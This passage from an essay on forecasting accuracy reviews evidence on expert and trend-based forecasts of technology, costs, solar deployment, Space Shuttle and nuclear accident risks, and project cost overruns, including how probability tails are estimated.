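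The row for expert opinion comes almost entirely from RAND. Two-thirds of its events have no date of occurrence, but the 19 that did happen came six years sooner than the experts expected, on average. This is weak evidence for the complaint that technologies either arrive faster than people expect or hardly get anywhere, because 19 events is a small sample and slower ones may still happen. Mullins also found RAND forecasts that seemed to have come true before they were made, such as one for a rocket weapon that a soldier could carry, which had existed since the bazooka in 1942. Mullins took such cases as a sign that the graders had misunderstood the forecast.

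The same row allows a rough check on the medians. RAND's experts gave dates by which they thought each event was as likely as not to have happened, so about half of the events should have happened by then. Even counting the three expert forecasts that Mullins removed, at most 22 of 61 have a recorded date, early or late. For the developments they chose to list, the experts' median dates were too early.

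The report's claim that every method beats an uninformed guess is less convincing. Mullins estimated that random dates would succeed 21% of the time, then tested whether each method did significantly worse than that. Expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time, which wasn't significantly worse but doesn't show that it beat random dates. The 21% estimate also depends on the assumption that every event was equally likely in each year of a 59-year period. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study, wrote that he didn't find this baseline convincing.

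Mullins's data includes no forecasts that something would not happen, so the study could detect errors by enthusiasts like Simon but not by sceptics like Newcomb. In this data, only events that happened earlier than predicted could show that forecasters had too little imagination.

### Whether the records can be scored

Muehlhauser concluded that it is hard to learn much from old forecasting exercises. Many forecasts are too vague to grade. For example, RAND predicted that a central data store with "wide access" would exist between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands of users or billions. Even when a forecast is precise, the records needed to check it may be missing. Forecasters also had little reason to try hard for accuracy, since nobody involved in the prominent exercises he looked at ever went back to check the forecasts.

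The forecasters almost never gave probabilities, which is the biggest obstacle to using their records to study extreme outcomes. If a third of a set of forecasts come true, the forecasters were badly overconfident if they meant 90% and roughly right if they meant 35%. Without forecast distributions, we can't test whether extreme outcomes happened more often than forecasters expected. Comparing forecasters is also difficult, because anyone can get a high score by predicting easy things. The old records support the conclusion that people who listed specific breakthroughs with dates usually expected too many of them too soon, but they provide very little evidence about whether those people would have given a suitable probability to something far outside their expectations.

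The same problems explain how two writers could reach different verdicts on famous futurists. The economist Tyler Cowen had suggested looking at how well past thinkers predicted the future, without selecting those who became famous for being right. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems ... fine*, tried this with the nonfiction predictions of mid-20th-century science-fiction writers. He judged their record neither great nor terrible, and thought that futurism might therefore work well enough. Dan Luu (2022), in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, instead chose people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists whose predictions were old enough to evaluate, and judged their record quite bad.

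Both men chose forecasters without looking at their scores, so neither was simply collecting anecdotes. But they studied different people, and each had to decide how much credit to give a vague success. *Charitable reads of anti-AGI x-risk arguments, part 1* objects that some of the hits in Karnofsky's study are very general, such as Isaac Asimov's expectation in 1983 that people would be more concerned about pollution in 2019. Asimov's more specific predictions included moon settlements and nearly unlimited fusion power by 2020, and both failed. The objection seems right to me about specific scenarios, but a general forecast can still be useful. A count of hits that mixes general and specific forecasts is hard to interpret.

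### Jumps in technological progress

Another approach is to study how often technology itself breaks from its past trend, without looking at forecasters. The research group AI Impacts did this to help judge whether AI might improve abruptly. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) measures each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, suppose a record has been rising by 2 units a year and stands at 600, and five years later a new invention raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only 5, so the jump is 95 years.

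The group called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it. Across 38 trends, it found 14 large and robust jumps, spread over 12 of the trends. Ten events caused them, since one event can affect several measures. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, describes them:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
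- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and the second
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
- the George Washington Bridge
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental ballistic missile
- a superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen

On average, a trend had about 0.001 large and robust jumps a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one is about 2% over twenty years and 5% over fifty. A forecaster following a hundred unrelated measures for twenty years would expect about two jumps. These figures are best read as a loose upper limit, because the group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in this sample, large and robust jumps accounted for only 14% of all progress in the trends.

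The results also depend on what is measured and which past trend it is compared with. The first Atlantic cable took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Penicillin was a celebrated invention, but it caused no jump of even ten years in the trend of American syphilis deaths. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if we expect ships to grow by a steady amount or a steady percentage each year, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if we fit the accelerating curve that warships had been following.

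A jump in a trend also may not surprise a forecaster. Aircraft had been getting faster for years before 1919, but they couldn't cross the Atlantic until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When it did, the record for crossing the ocean suddenly became roughly four times faster. Grace points out that ballistic missiles had a similar threshold, and that someone tracking rocket speeds could plausibly have predicted the jump.

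Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, came closer to a true surprise. Physicists understood the theory of 1957 to rule out superconductivity at more than about 30 degrees Celsius above absolute zero. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected kind of material that superconducted at around that limit, and a year later a related one did so at more than 90 degrees above absolute zero, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. A forecaster who knew the theory might have given such a jump a lower probability than one who knew only the past record.

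## Forecasts of technology costs and performance

Researchers can use cost records to run thousands of tests of forecasts based only on past trends. Many industries have yearly figures for the cost of a transistor, a plastic or a watt of solar capacity, so nobody has to argue about whether a forecast came true. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, collected such figures for 66 technologies, applied one simple forecasting rule to 53 of them, and worked out how large its errors should be.

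### A random walk with drift

The rule uses the logarithm of cost, because technologies tend to get cheaper by a steady percentage rather than a steady amount. If y(t) is the log of the cost in year t, the model is

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and a drift of −0.10 means that costs fall by about 10% a year. The last term is that year's shock, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after an unusually good year, costs keep falling from the new, lower level instead of returning to the old trend line.

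Farmer and Lafond put themselves in some past year and proceeded as follows:

1. Take the latest six years of costs, which give five yearly changes.
2. Average the five changes to estimate the drift. This is the same as dividing the total change by five.
3. Assume that the drift continues, so that the log of the cost in τ years will be today's value plus τ times the estimated drift.
4. Compare the forecast with the actual cost, then move on a year and repeat.

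The error has two sources. The τ future shocks each have variance K², so together they add τK². The estimated drift is also wrong, because it is an average of only m noisy changes, and its variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies that mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives

variance of the error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

With five changes and a horizon of 20 years, the factor in brackets is 20 + 400/5 = 100. If the forecaster knew the true drift, it would be 20. So four-fifths of the expected squared error comes from not knowing the drift, and the rest comes from future surprises.

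The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same five changes. If those changes happen to be similar, the estimate will be too low and the prediction interval too narrow. The error divided by its estimated standard deviation follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, in this case four, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution that would apply if the true standard deviation were known. The chance of an error more than three times the estimated standard deviation is about 4%, compared with 0.27% under a normal distribution. Every shock in the model is normal, so the heavy tails come entirely from the forecaster not knowing how volatile the technology is.

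The table shows how this affects a 20-year forecast for a product that costs $100 today. I assume the estimated drift is −0.10 and the estimated K is 0.10, which is ordinary for the chemicals in the data. The median forecast is $13.50 in every row.

| What the forecaster allows for | Variance factor | 90% interval for the cost in 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Future shocks only | 20 | $6.50 to $28 |
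| Future shocks and an uncertain drift | 100 | $2.60 to $70 |
| The same, with K also uncertain | 100 | $1.60 to $114 |
| The same, with good and bad years coming in runs | about 171 | $0.80 to $220 |

A forecaster who fits a trend line and allows only for future shocks will therefore give far too narrow a range, even if they are right about the direction of progress. A correctly calculated 90% interval from six years of data allows for the product costing more in 20 years than it does now. With 33 yearly changes, the number Farmer and Lafond had for solar modules, the factor falls from 100 to 32.

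To test how much extreme years matter, Farmer and Lafond simulated the model with heavy-tailed yearly shocks, which made such years much more common. The errors grew mainly at short horizons and hardly changed at long ones. Over 20 years, an extreme year is only one shock among many, while a mistake about the drift adds up every year. However, they compared average squared errors, which are a poor guide to how often the very largest errors occur.

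### How the rule performed

The rule produced 6,391 forecasts with horizons of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond attributed the excess to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. The last row of the table includes this effect. Farmer and Lafond chose its strength to make the predicted errors match the observed ones, so the overall width of the intervals was partly fitted after the fact. A weaker autocorrelation, closer to the average in the separate series, made the intervals too narrow.

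After this adjustment, the errors followed the Student t distribution closely, and large misses in both directions were about as common as the forecasts implied. The forecasts had no significant bias at horizons of up to 11 years. At longer horizons, progress was slightly slower than the rule predicted. This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that technology in general improves faster than its past trend.

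Technologies with faster progress were less predictable. The yearly standard deviation was about 0.02 for milk, 0.15 for solar modules and 0.83 for DNA sequencing, and a linear fit of volatility to the speed of improvement explained 87% of the variation. Earlier we saw that whether forecasts need heavy tails depends on whether forecasters can tell in advance which technologies are volatile. For costs, it seems they partly can, so a technology that has been improving very fast should get a wide interval from the start.

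The selection of technologies makes the rule look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 of the 66 technologies because their costs hadn't fallen significantly, judging this on each technology's whole record, including the years the rule was supposed to forecast. They could therefore have excluded a technology that improved for six years and then stalled, because it stalled. The 13 included crude oil, petrol and nuclear electricity. Their results held when they randomly removed half the remaining technologies, but we can't infer from this what would happen if the 13 were put back. I suspect the slight overprediction at long horizons would be larger.

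### Experience curves

The main rival to a time trend is the experience curve, also known as Wright's law after a 1936 study of aircraft. It holds that costs fall by a constant percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. For solar modules the figure is about 23%. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, turned the curve into a probability forecast by writing it in yearly changes:

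change in log cost = ω × change in log cumulative production + noise

They tested the curve on 51 technologies with the same rolling five-change method. The curve needs future production as an input, so they gave it the actual figures. Even with this advantage, it did only slightly better than the plain time trend. When one forecast missed badly, the other usually missed by a similar amount in the same direction.

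This is because cumulative production tends to grow at a steady percentage rate. Fluctuations in one year's output barely change the running total, so the curve is effectively a time trend measured in production instead of years. For solar modules, ω is −0.38 and log cumulative production grew by 0.318 a year. Their product, −0.121, is the same drift that fitting a time trend gives directly. If cumulative production grows at a constant rate, the error formula also reduces to the one above, including the squared term.

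Lafond and colleagues then applied the histogram test described earlier, checking where each outcome fell within its forecast distribution, and found the results compatible with the model. They warn that their data, taken from published experience curves, is probably not a fair sample of technologies. Their forecasts also leave out a large source of error, because a real forecaster has to predict how much of the technology people will build.

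### Experts compared with trends

Expert elicitation is a structured way of asking specialists for probabilistic forecasts, usually a median and a 90% interval. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared it with trend and experience-curve models for six energy technologies, checking forecasts made from various past years against the costs observed in 2019. The models' 90% intervals contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' did. The experts' intervals for 2030 were also narrower than the models'.

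According to CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, the median forecasts from both experts and models were above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. So the experts seem to have made two of the errors described in the first section, giving intervals that were too narrow and medians that implied too little progress. The models also underestimated progress, which suggests that the energy industry itself had changed. Meng and colleagues point to government policies and market forces that affected the whole sector.

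Six technologies over ten years or less is a small sample. Even if the medians had been well calibrated and the technologies unrelated, at least five of the six costs would have come in below their medians about 11% of the time. The researchers point out that the technologies were related, which makes the result weaker evidence than it would be if they were not.

Other comparisons from the same industry and period point the same way:

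- Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* compared a 2015 survey of wind experts with costs in 2019 and 2020, and reported that most had not anticipated the fall. Onshore wind had been getting cheaper two to four times faster, for each doubling of capacity, than its long-term record.
- *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 forecasts for electric trucks, which put battery packs at about $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024.
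- Altiorem's *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, a summary of a 2021 paper by Rupert Way and colleagues, reports that large energy and climate models assumed solar costs would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020. They fell by about 15% a year. Over ten years, that is the difference between a 23% reduction and an 80% one.

Some of those energy models included a minimum cost for solar power. Such a floor gives every lower cost a probability of zero, which is an extreme case of a tail that is too thin. Actual costs repeatedly fell below these floors. Forecasters may also have avoided predicting large cost declines for social reasons. The researcher Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, even though solar costs had already fallen that much.

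These comparisons shouldn't count as three further tests of human judgement. Wind, solar and batteries benefited from some of the same policies, and people probably wrote about these forecasts because the misses were so large. Meng and colleagues' comparison is better evidence because it includes every technology for which they had both elicited forecasts and observed costs.

### The International Energy Agency and solar power

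The best-known errors are in forecasts of how much solar capacity the world would build. The International Energy Agency (IEA) publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that many governments and companies use for planning. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer studied every edition from 1993 to 2022 and reported in pv magazine that the projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, but the projections of solar power were much too low. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* reports that each new edition raised the starting point to match the latest figures but barely changed the trend projected from there.

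The IEA responds that these are scenarios, not forecasts. For many years its main scenario assumed that governments would keep their existing policies and renew them when they expired, so some of the error arose because governments did more. But that can't be the whole explanation, because even in the IEA's 2022 scenario for reaching global net-zero emissions by 2050, solar installations peak at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. The world installed 605 gigawatts in 2025, according to pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026).

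The scenarios have no probabilities attached, so we can judge whether they were too high or too low, but not whether their ranges contained the outcome as often as they should have. The thirty editions also repeat one judgement about one technology, that its growth was about to level off, so we can't count them as thirty separate failures.

The more recent record is less one-sided. In an October 2025 report, the IEA forecast nearly 600 gigawatts of solar installations for the year, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). That was almost exactly right, although three-quarters of the year had passed. In the same report, the IEA cut its 2024 forecast for the growth of all renewable capacity by 2030 from 5,500 to 4,600 gigawatts, mainly because of policy changes in the United States and China, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy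 shifts*. If the cut proves justified, the 2024 forecast will have been too high.

The agency still expects annual solar installations to level off. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* reports that the 2025 *Outlook* projects an average of 540 gigawatts a year in one scenario and 650 in the other. The lower figure is less than the world installed in 2025. The agency may be underestimating solar again, or growth may finally be slowing.

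Extrapolating solar's growth would also have been unreliable. Farmer and Lafond did this in their 2015 paper and projected that solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They contrasted this with an IEA scenario, optimistic by the agency's standards, in which solar panels supplied 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied a little over 8% of electricity in 2025, and a smaller share of all energy, so the extrapolation was far too high. The IEA scenario now looks too low, since solar output more than doubled between 2022 and 2025 and roughly one more doubling would reach 16%. Farmer and Lafond gave no error estimates for their projection and noted that production seems more likely than cost to depart from a steady exponential trend.

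### Costs that forecasters put too low

Nuclear power is the clearest case of the opposite error, in which forecasts of cost are too low. Farmer and Lafond report that the cost of nuclear electricity in the United States roughly doubled or tripled over the decades after the first commercial plant opened in 1956, while solar modules became about 2,330 times cheaper. Citing a 2009 study by Cooper, they add that forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. This error concerns the whole industry and is in addition to any overruns on single projects. It is nearly as large as the error in the energy models' solar forecasts, which were about a factor of four too high after ten years.

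The IEA made a similar pair of mistakes about deployment. Teske's *IEA World Energy Outlook* reviewed two decades of the agency's reports and found that they overestimated nuclear power, carbon capture and fossil fuels, and underestimated renewables. Forecasters would make this combination of errors if they expected all the low-carbon options to do moderately well, but not if they were generally biased against new technology. The first explanation is close to the original complaint that forecasts cluster around moderate outcomes.

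Solar and nuclear power are famous because their results were so extreme, so these two cases can't establish that forecasters underpredict extreme outcomes. Making similar forecasts for both was a mistake only if forecasters had information that distinguished them.

There is some evidence that forecasters underestimated how far the costs of some new technologies would fall. Frontier Economics' *Low carbon technology cost evolutions* compared British government projections with the results of electricity auctions. Solar and offshore wind, which developers can build in small increments and improve as they go, repeatedly cost less than projected. Large projects with bespoke designs, such as nuclear plants, gained much less from learning and economies of scale. An engineer could have seen this difference in the designs before the costs were known.

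*Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues asked experts how complex a technology's components were and how much each installation had to be customised, rather than asking them for future costs. They then converted the answers into a range of learning rates based on the record of other technologies. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. The result is promising, but it covers three technologies whose costs were already known, and overlap can be high just because a range is wide.

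Hydrogen is a harder case for this approach. An electrolyser makes hydrogen by splitting water with electricity, and factories can mass-produce the stack of repeated units at its core. Yet forecasters in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was. The cost of hydrogen also includes the rest of the plant and its construction. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) found that projections for these parts can differ materially even at the same learning rate, depending on whether the modeller assumes that experience spreads between regions and types of equipment. The random-walk formula does not account for these assumptions, so even its wide intervals may be too narrow for a technology with a short record.

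## Accidents and cost overruns

Forecasts of accidents and cost overruns are the closest historical match to forecasts of technological catastrophe, because the forecaster has to put a number on a bad outcome that has seldom or never happened. The best-documented accident forecasts concern the Space Shuttle and nuclear power. They show how people arrived at their numbers. But these forecasts are well known because the accidents happened, so the forecaster's dilemma applies and they can't show how often such forecasts fail. Records of large projects are better evidence of that frequency, because researchers collected them whether or not the projects went well.

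### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two vehicles with their crews, Challenger on the 25th flight and Columbia on the 113th. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that managers had put the chance of such a loss at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers had put it at about 1 in 100. He pointed out that the managers' figure implied NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

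The chance of two or more losses in 135 flights was 39% if the risk of loss was 1 in 100 on every flight, and about one in a million if it was 1 in 100,000.

The managers could have started from the record of other rockets. A safety officer had counted nearly 2,900 earlier flights, of which 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be close to 1.

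Managers also took each safe return as evidence of safety. On several flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the booster rockets. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only if the damage went three times as deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode at all, so any erosion showed that nobody understood the joint, and the next flight could cause deeper erosion.

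A much better estimate existed before the accident. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, list the Shuttle's risk assessments over 28 years. In 1982 a contractor relied on engineering judgement and put the risk between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later another contractor made more use of failure data and put it at about 1 in 35.

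Near the end of the programme, NASA used what it had learned to recalculate the risk of past flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after the accidents. Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, reports figures obtained by the newspaper Florida Today: 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 for the next 16, and 1 in 90 by the end. The engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore about right for the last flights and roughly ten times too low for the early ones.

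The accident record can't confirm these later figures. They imply 2.6 losses in the first 25 flights, and there was only one, though even if the figures were correct, there would be one loss or none about a quarter of the time. They also rely on knowledge that nobody had in 1986. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed analysis could have found at the time. Such an analysis would therefore have given about 1 in 50, still two thousand times the managers' figure.

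Estimates of the Shuttle's risk rose after the Challenger accident and then fell again. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a study for NASA soon after the accident put the risk at 1 in 78. Later assessments put it at 1 in 131 in 1995 and 1 in 234 in 1998. Around that time, NASA changed how it applied insulating foam to the fuel tank, to comply with a rule against Freon. More foam began to hit the Shuttle in flight, which raised the total risk by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues. In 2003 a piece of foam broke Columbia's wing. Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that O-rings could fail in the cold, and before the Columbia accident that foam could do damage, but they underestimated the probabilities.

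### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers had no long accident record to consult. In 1957 the US Atomic Energy Commission asked experts to estimate the chance of a worst-case reactor accident, and they put it at about one in a million per year for each reactor, according to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*. The commission admitted that nobody knew the true figure or ever would.

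The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) replaced the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led the work, which combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system then works. A fault tree starts with the failure of one of those systems and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate how often the whole system would fail even if it never has.

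Suppose that a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and that either of two pumps can then cool the reactor's core. Each pump fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail one time in 10,000, and the core melts once in 10 million years. But if 5% of pump failures have a cause that disables every pump at once, such as a flood, the core melts about once in 1.7 million years, six times as often. Adding a third pump makes the error from assuming independence larger. The estimate falls to one melted core in a billion years, but the true rate is still about one in 2 million, because the shared cause disables the third pump too.

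Rasmussen's team knew about such problems and examined thousands of accident paths, including floods, earthquakes and operator errors. They estimated the chance of a core melting at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, and thought their accident probabilities could be off by about a factor of five either way. They couldn't prove that their list of accidents was complete, but thought they were unlikely to have missed one that would change the total much. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later wrote in its own history that the summary presented the low probabilities "with an assurance that belied its underlying uncertainty".

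By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years, with three core-melt accidents: Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. That is about one in 5,000 reactor-years, or four times the predicted rate. At the predicted rate, the expected number of accidents was 0.75, and the chance of three or more was about 4%. But the observed rate is within the factor of five that the team had allowed.

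The causes of the accidents undermine the 1975 calculation more than their number does. Benjamin and colleagues class only Fukushima as a risk that analysts already knew. Three Mile Island became a meltdown mainly because of inadequate control-room instruments, a factor the 1975 calculation had left out. Chernobyl's operators took actions that no risk analysis of the time covered.

The industry reasonably replies that reactors differ and that operators change them after every accident, so a worldwide average over sixty years may not describe any plant now running. The 1975 study covered only American water-cooled designs, and Chernobyl was a different kind of reactor, designed in the Soviet Union. Excluding it leaves two accidents. If the number of reactor-years stays about the same, the predicted rate gives a 17% chance of two or more accidents, so two would not be surprising. Older plants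 also seem to distort the average. Two of the three accidents came in the first 4,000 reactor-years and only one in the next 11,000, though splitting the record just after an accident exaggerates the improvement.

The reply works less well for the size of the accidents. Rasmussen's team put the chance of an accident causing $1 billion of property damage, a little over $4 billion in 2013 money, at about one in a million per reactor-year. At that rate, we would expect 0.015 such accidents over 15,080 reactor-years. There were two, or one without Chernobyl. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) estimates that Fukushima cost roughly $166 billion in 2013 money. That estimate includes some costs that the 1975 team left out, such as damage to the plant itself, but they are far too small to explain the gap. On the tail test described earlier, the forecast was perhaps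 a few times too low on occurrence and much further off on severity.

Wheatley and colleagues collected 174 nuclear accidents from 1946 to 2014, including those at mines and fuel plants, and estimated the cost of each. Fukushima alone accounts for nearly 60% of the total. For accidents after 1980 that cost at least $20 million, they fitted this rule:

chance that the cost exceeds x = (20 million / x)^0.55

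Under this rule, an accident ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. When the exponent is 1 or less, the tail is so heavy that the distribution has no finite average, and the average of any real record depends on the largest accident so far. Wheatley and colleagues expect losses of about $1.5 billion a year if no accident can be worse than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion a year if one could be ten times worse.

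They also found that accidents became less frequent after the 1970s, and that the median cost of those above $20 million fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards, while the tail became heavier. New safety measures may have prevented moderate accidents but not extreme ones. They also mention that companies may have begun reporting more small accidents, which would lower the median without any change in safety. The fit is based on 59 accidents, and Wheatley and colleagues call the uncertainty in their forecasts of future disasters tremendous.

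### Large projects

Cost overruns are much more common than meltdowns, so their tail is easier to measure. *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier than You Think* (Flyvbjerg and Budzier, 2011) examined 1,471 information-technology projects and found an average overrun of 27%, which most organisations could survive. But one project in six had an overrun that averaged 200%. Those projects alone contribute about 33 percentage points to the average, so the rest must have come in about 8% under budget on average. Adding 27% to every budget would therefore have set aside too much for most projects and far too little for the ones that could bankrupt the company.

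*The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) shows the same pattern in a larger collection, comparing estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project cost exactly what was estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. On average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. In the worst case, a job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000. By the tests in the first section, these forecasts had almost no bias in their medians, and the problem was in the upper tail.

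In the most recent version of the data, 18% of IT projects ran more than 50% over budget. Those projects had an average overrun of 447%, according to a book by Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner quoted in strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?* With that overrun, a project budgeted at $10 million would cost almost $55 million. A company that runs ten unrelated IT projects has an 87% chance that at least one will run more than 50% over budget.

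Other kinds of project have quite different tails. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026), the source of the table's figures, compares 23 project types. It measures costs from the final decision to build, adjusted for inflation.

| Type of project | Projects | Mean cost as a multiple of the estimate | Share more than 50% over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1.01 | 2% |
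| Roads | 2,086 | 1.15 | 10% |
| Rail | 372 | 1.39 | 27% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 1.73 | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 2.20 | 55% |

IT projects have large overruns less often than rail projects, but their mean overrun is nearly twice as large because their worst overruns are much larger. The 2% figure for solar represents one project out of 41, so the true rate of large overruns could be several times higher. Even so, there is a large gap between solar and nuclear power, which Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute to solar farms being built from identical repeated units. The same kind of design difference helps explain the two technologies' cost trends.

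Even the average IT overrun is hard to estimate. On the scale used above for nuclear accidents, the 2022 analysis put the tail exponent at about 1.3, which allows a finite mean, but found a still heavier tail among the largest overruns. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) puts the exponent at 1 or below, the lowest of the 23 types. If that estimate is right, the average overrun will tend to rise as researchers add projects, because larger samples are more likely to include rare, extreme overruns. The reported average rose from 27% in the 2011 sample to more than 70% in the later ones, although the samples also differed in other ways.

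These records don't directly show whether planners underestimate extreme overruns, because a budget is a single number and doesn't include the probability of a large overrun. Most of the IT budgets gave the most likely cost, which a project can exceed even if the estimate was sound. The reserves are indirect evidence that planners do underestimate extreme overruns. They were typically 15% of the budget at most, which is very little for an organisation with nearly a one in five chance of going 50% over, unless it keeps reserves small on purpose to discourage spending. Actual overruns may also be worse than those in the data, because only 29 of the 367 companies that Flyvbjerg and colleagues approached for the 2022 study agreed to take part, and the sample leaves out cancelled projects.

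### The chance that the model is wrong

The Shuttle managers and the reactor engineers made a similar mistake with very different amounts of care. Each gave the probability of disaster on the assumption that their reasoning was right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the full probability of a catastrophe X as

P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

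where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the argument behind the estimate. A risk report normally supplies only P(X | sound).

In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in 1,000 that the report's argument has a serious flaw, and one chance in 1,000 of catastrophe if it does. Multiplied together, these add a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Making the report's calculation more precise would hardly change the total, because nearly all the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

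The effect on the Shuttle estimate is just as large. Suppose a manager had been 90% sure that the argument for a failure risk of 1 in 100,000 was right, and had expected the Shuttle to fail as often as earlier rockets, 1 time in 25, if it was wrong. The combined risk is 0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.04, or about 1 in 250, which is 400 times the risk if the argument were certain to be right.

The chance that the report contains a flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if all journals received as much scrutiny as top journals do, they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though such errors can kill patients.

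Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flawed argument could overstate a risk as easily as understate it. But an estimate of one in a billion can rise much further than it can fall. For an estimate of 10%, a small chance of error makes little difference, and a large one could move the estimate either way. The correction therefore matters little for the probabilities people give for AI catastrophe, which *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes as very far from tiny.

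It is harder to estimate the probability of disaster given that the argument is flawed. For the Shuttle, analysts could base this estimate on other rockets. For something without precedent, they have to guess, and the guess determines the answer. The formula is good for showing that a tiny estimate is unreliable, but it often can't produce a better one. A second, independent argument helps more, because both arguments would have to fail.

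### Disasters that did not happen

Some feared disasters never happened. Before the Large Hadron Collider started up in 2008, critics worried that its particle collisions might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano put the probability below 10^-40 in a talk, and argues that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning must be far larger than that. In the 1970s, biologists paused some gene-splicing experiments for fear of creating a dangerous organism, but decades of such work have caused no known epidemic. Many people expected widespread computer failures on 1 January 2000, but the faults that appeared were mostly minor.

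Feared disasters that did not happen are weak evidence of overprediction, because a count of zero does little to separate a small risk from a negligible one. Suppose that people feared ten independent disasters and gave each a 5% chance. If they were calibrated, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the ten would happen. The absence of disasters would refute their forecasts only if they had given much higher probabilities. At 50% each, the chance that none would happen is about 1 in 1,000.

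Clean records are equally poor evidence of safety. If the Shuttle's risk had been 1 in 9 per flight, it would still have had about a 6% chance of making 24 safe flights in a row. American reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a meltdown when Rasmussen's team reported. Even if the true risk had been ten times the team's estimate, there would have been a 90% chance of no meltdown in that time.

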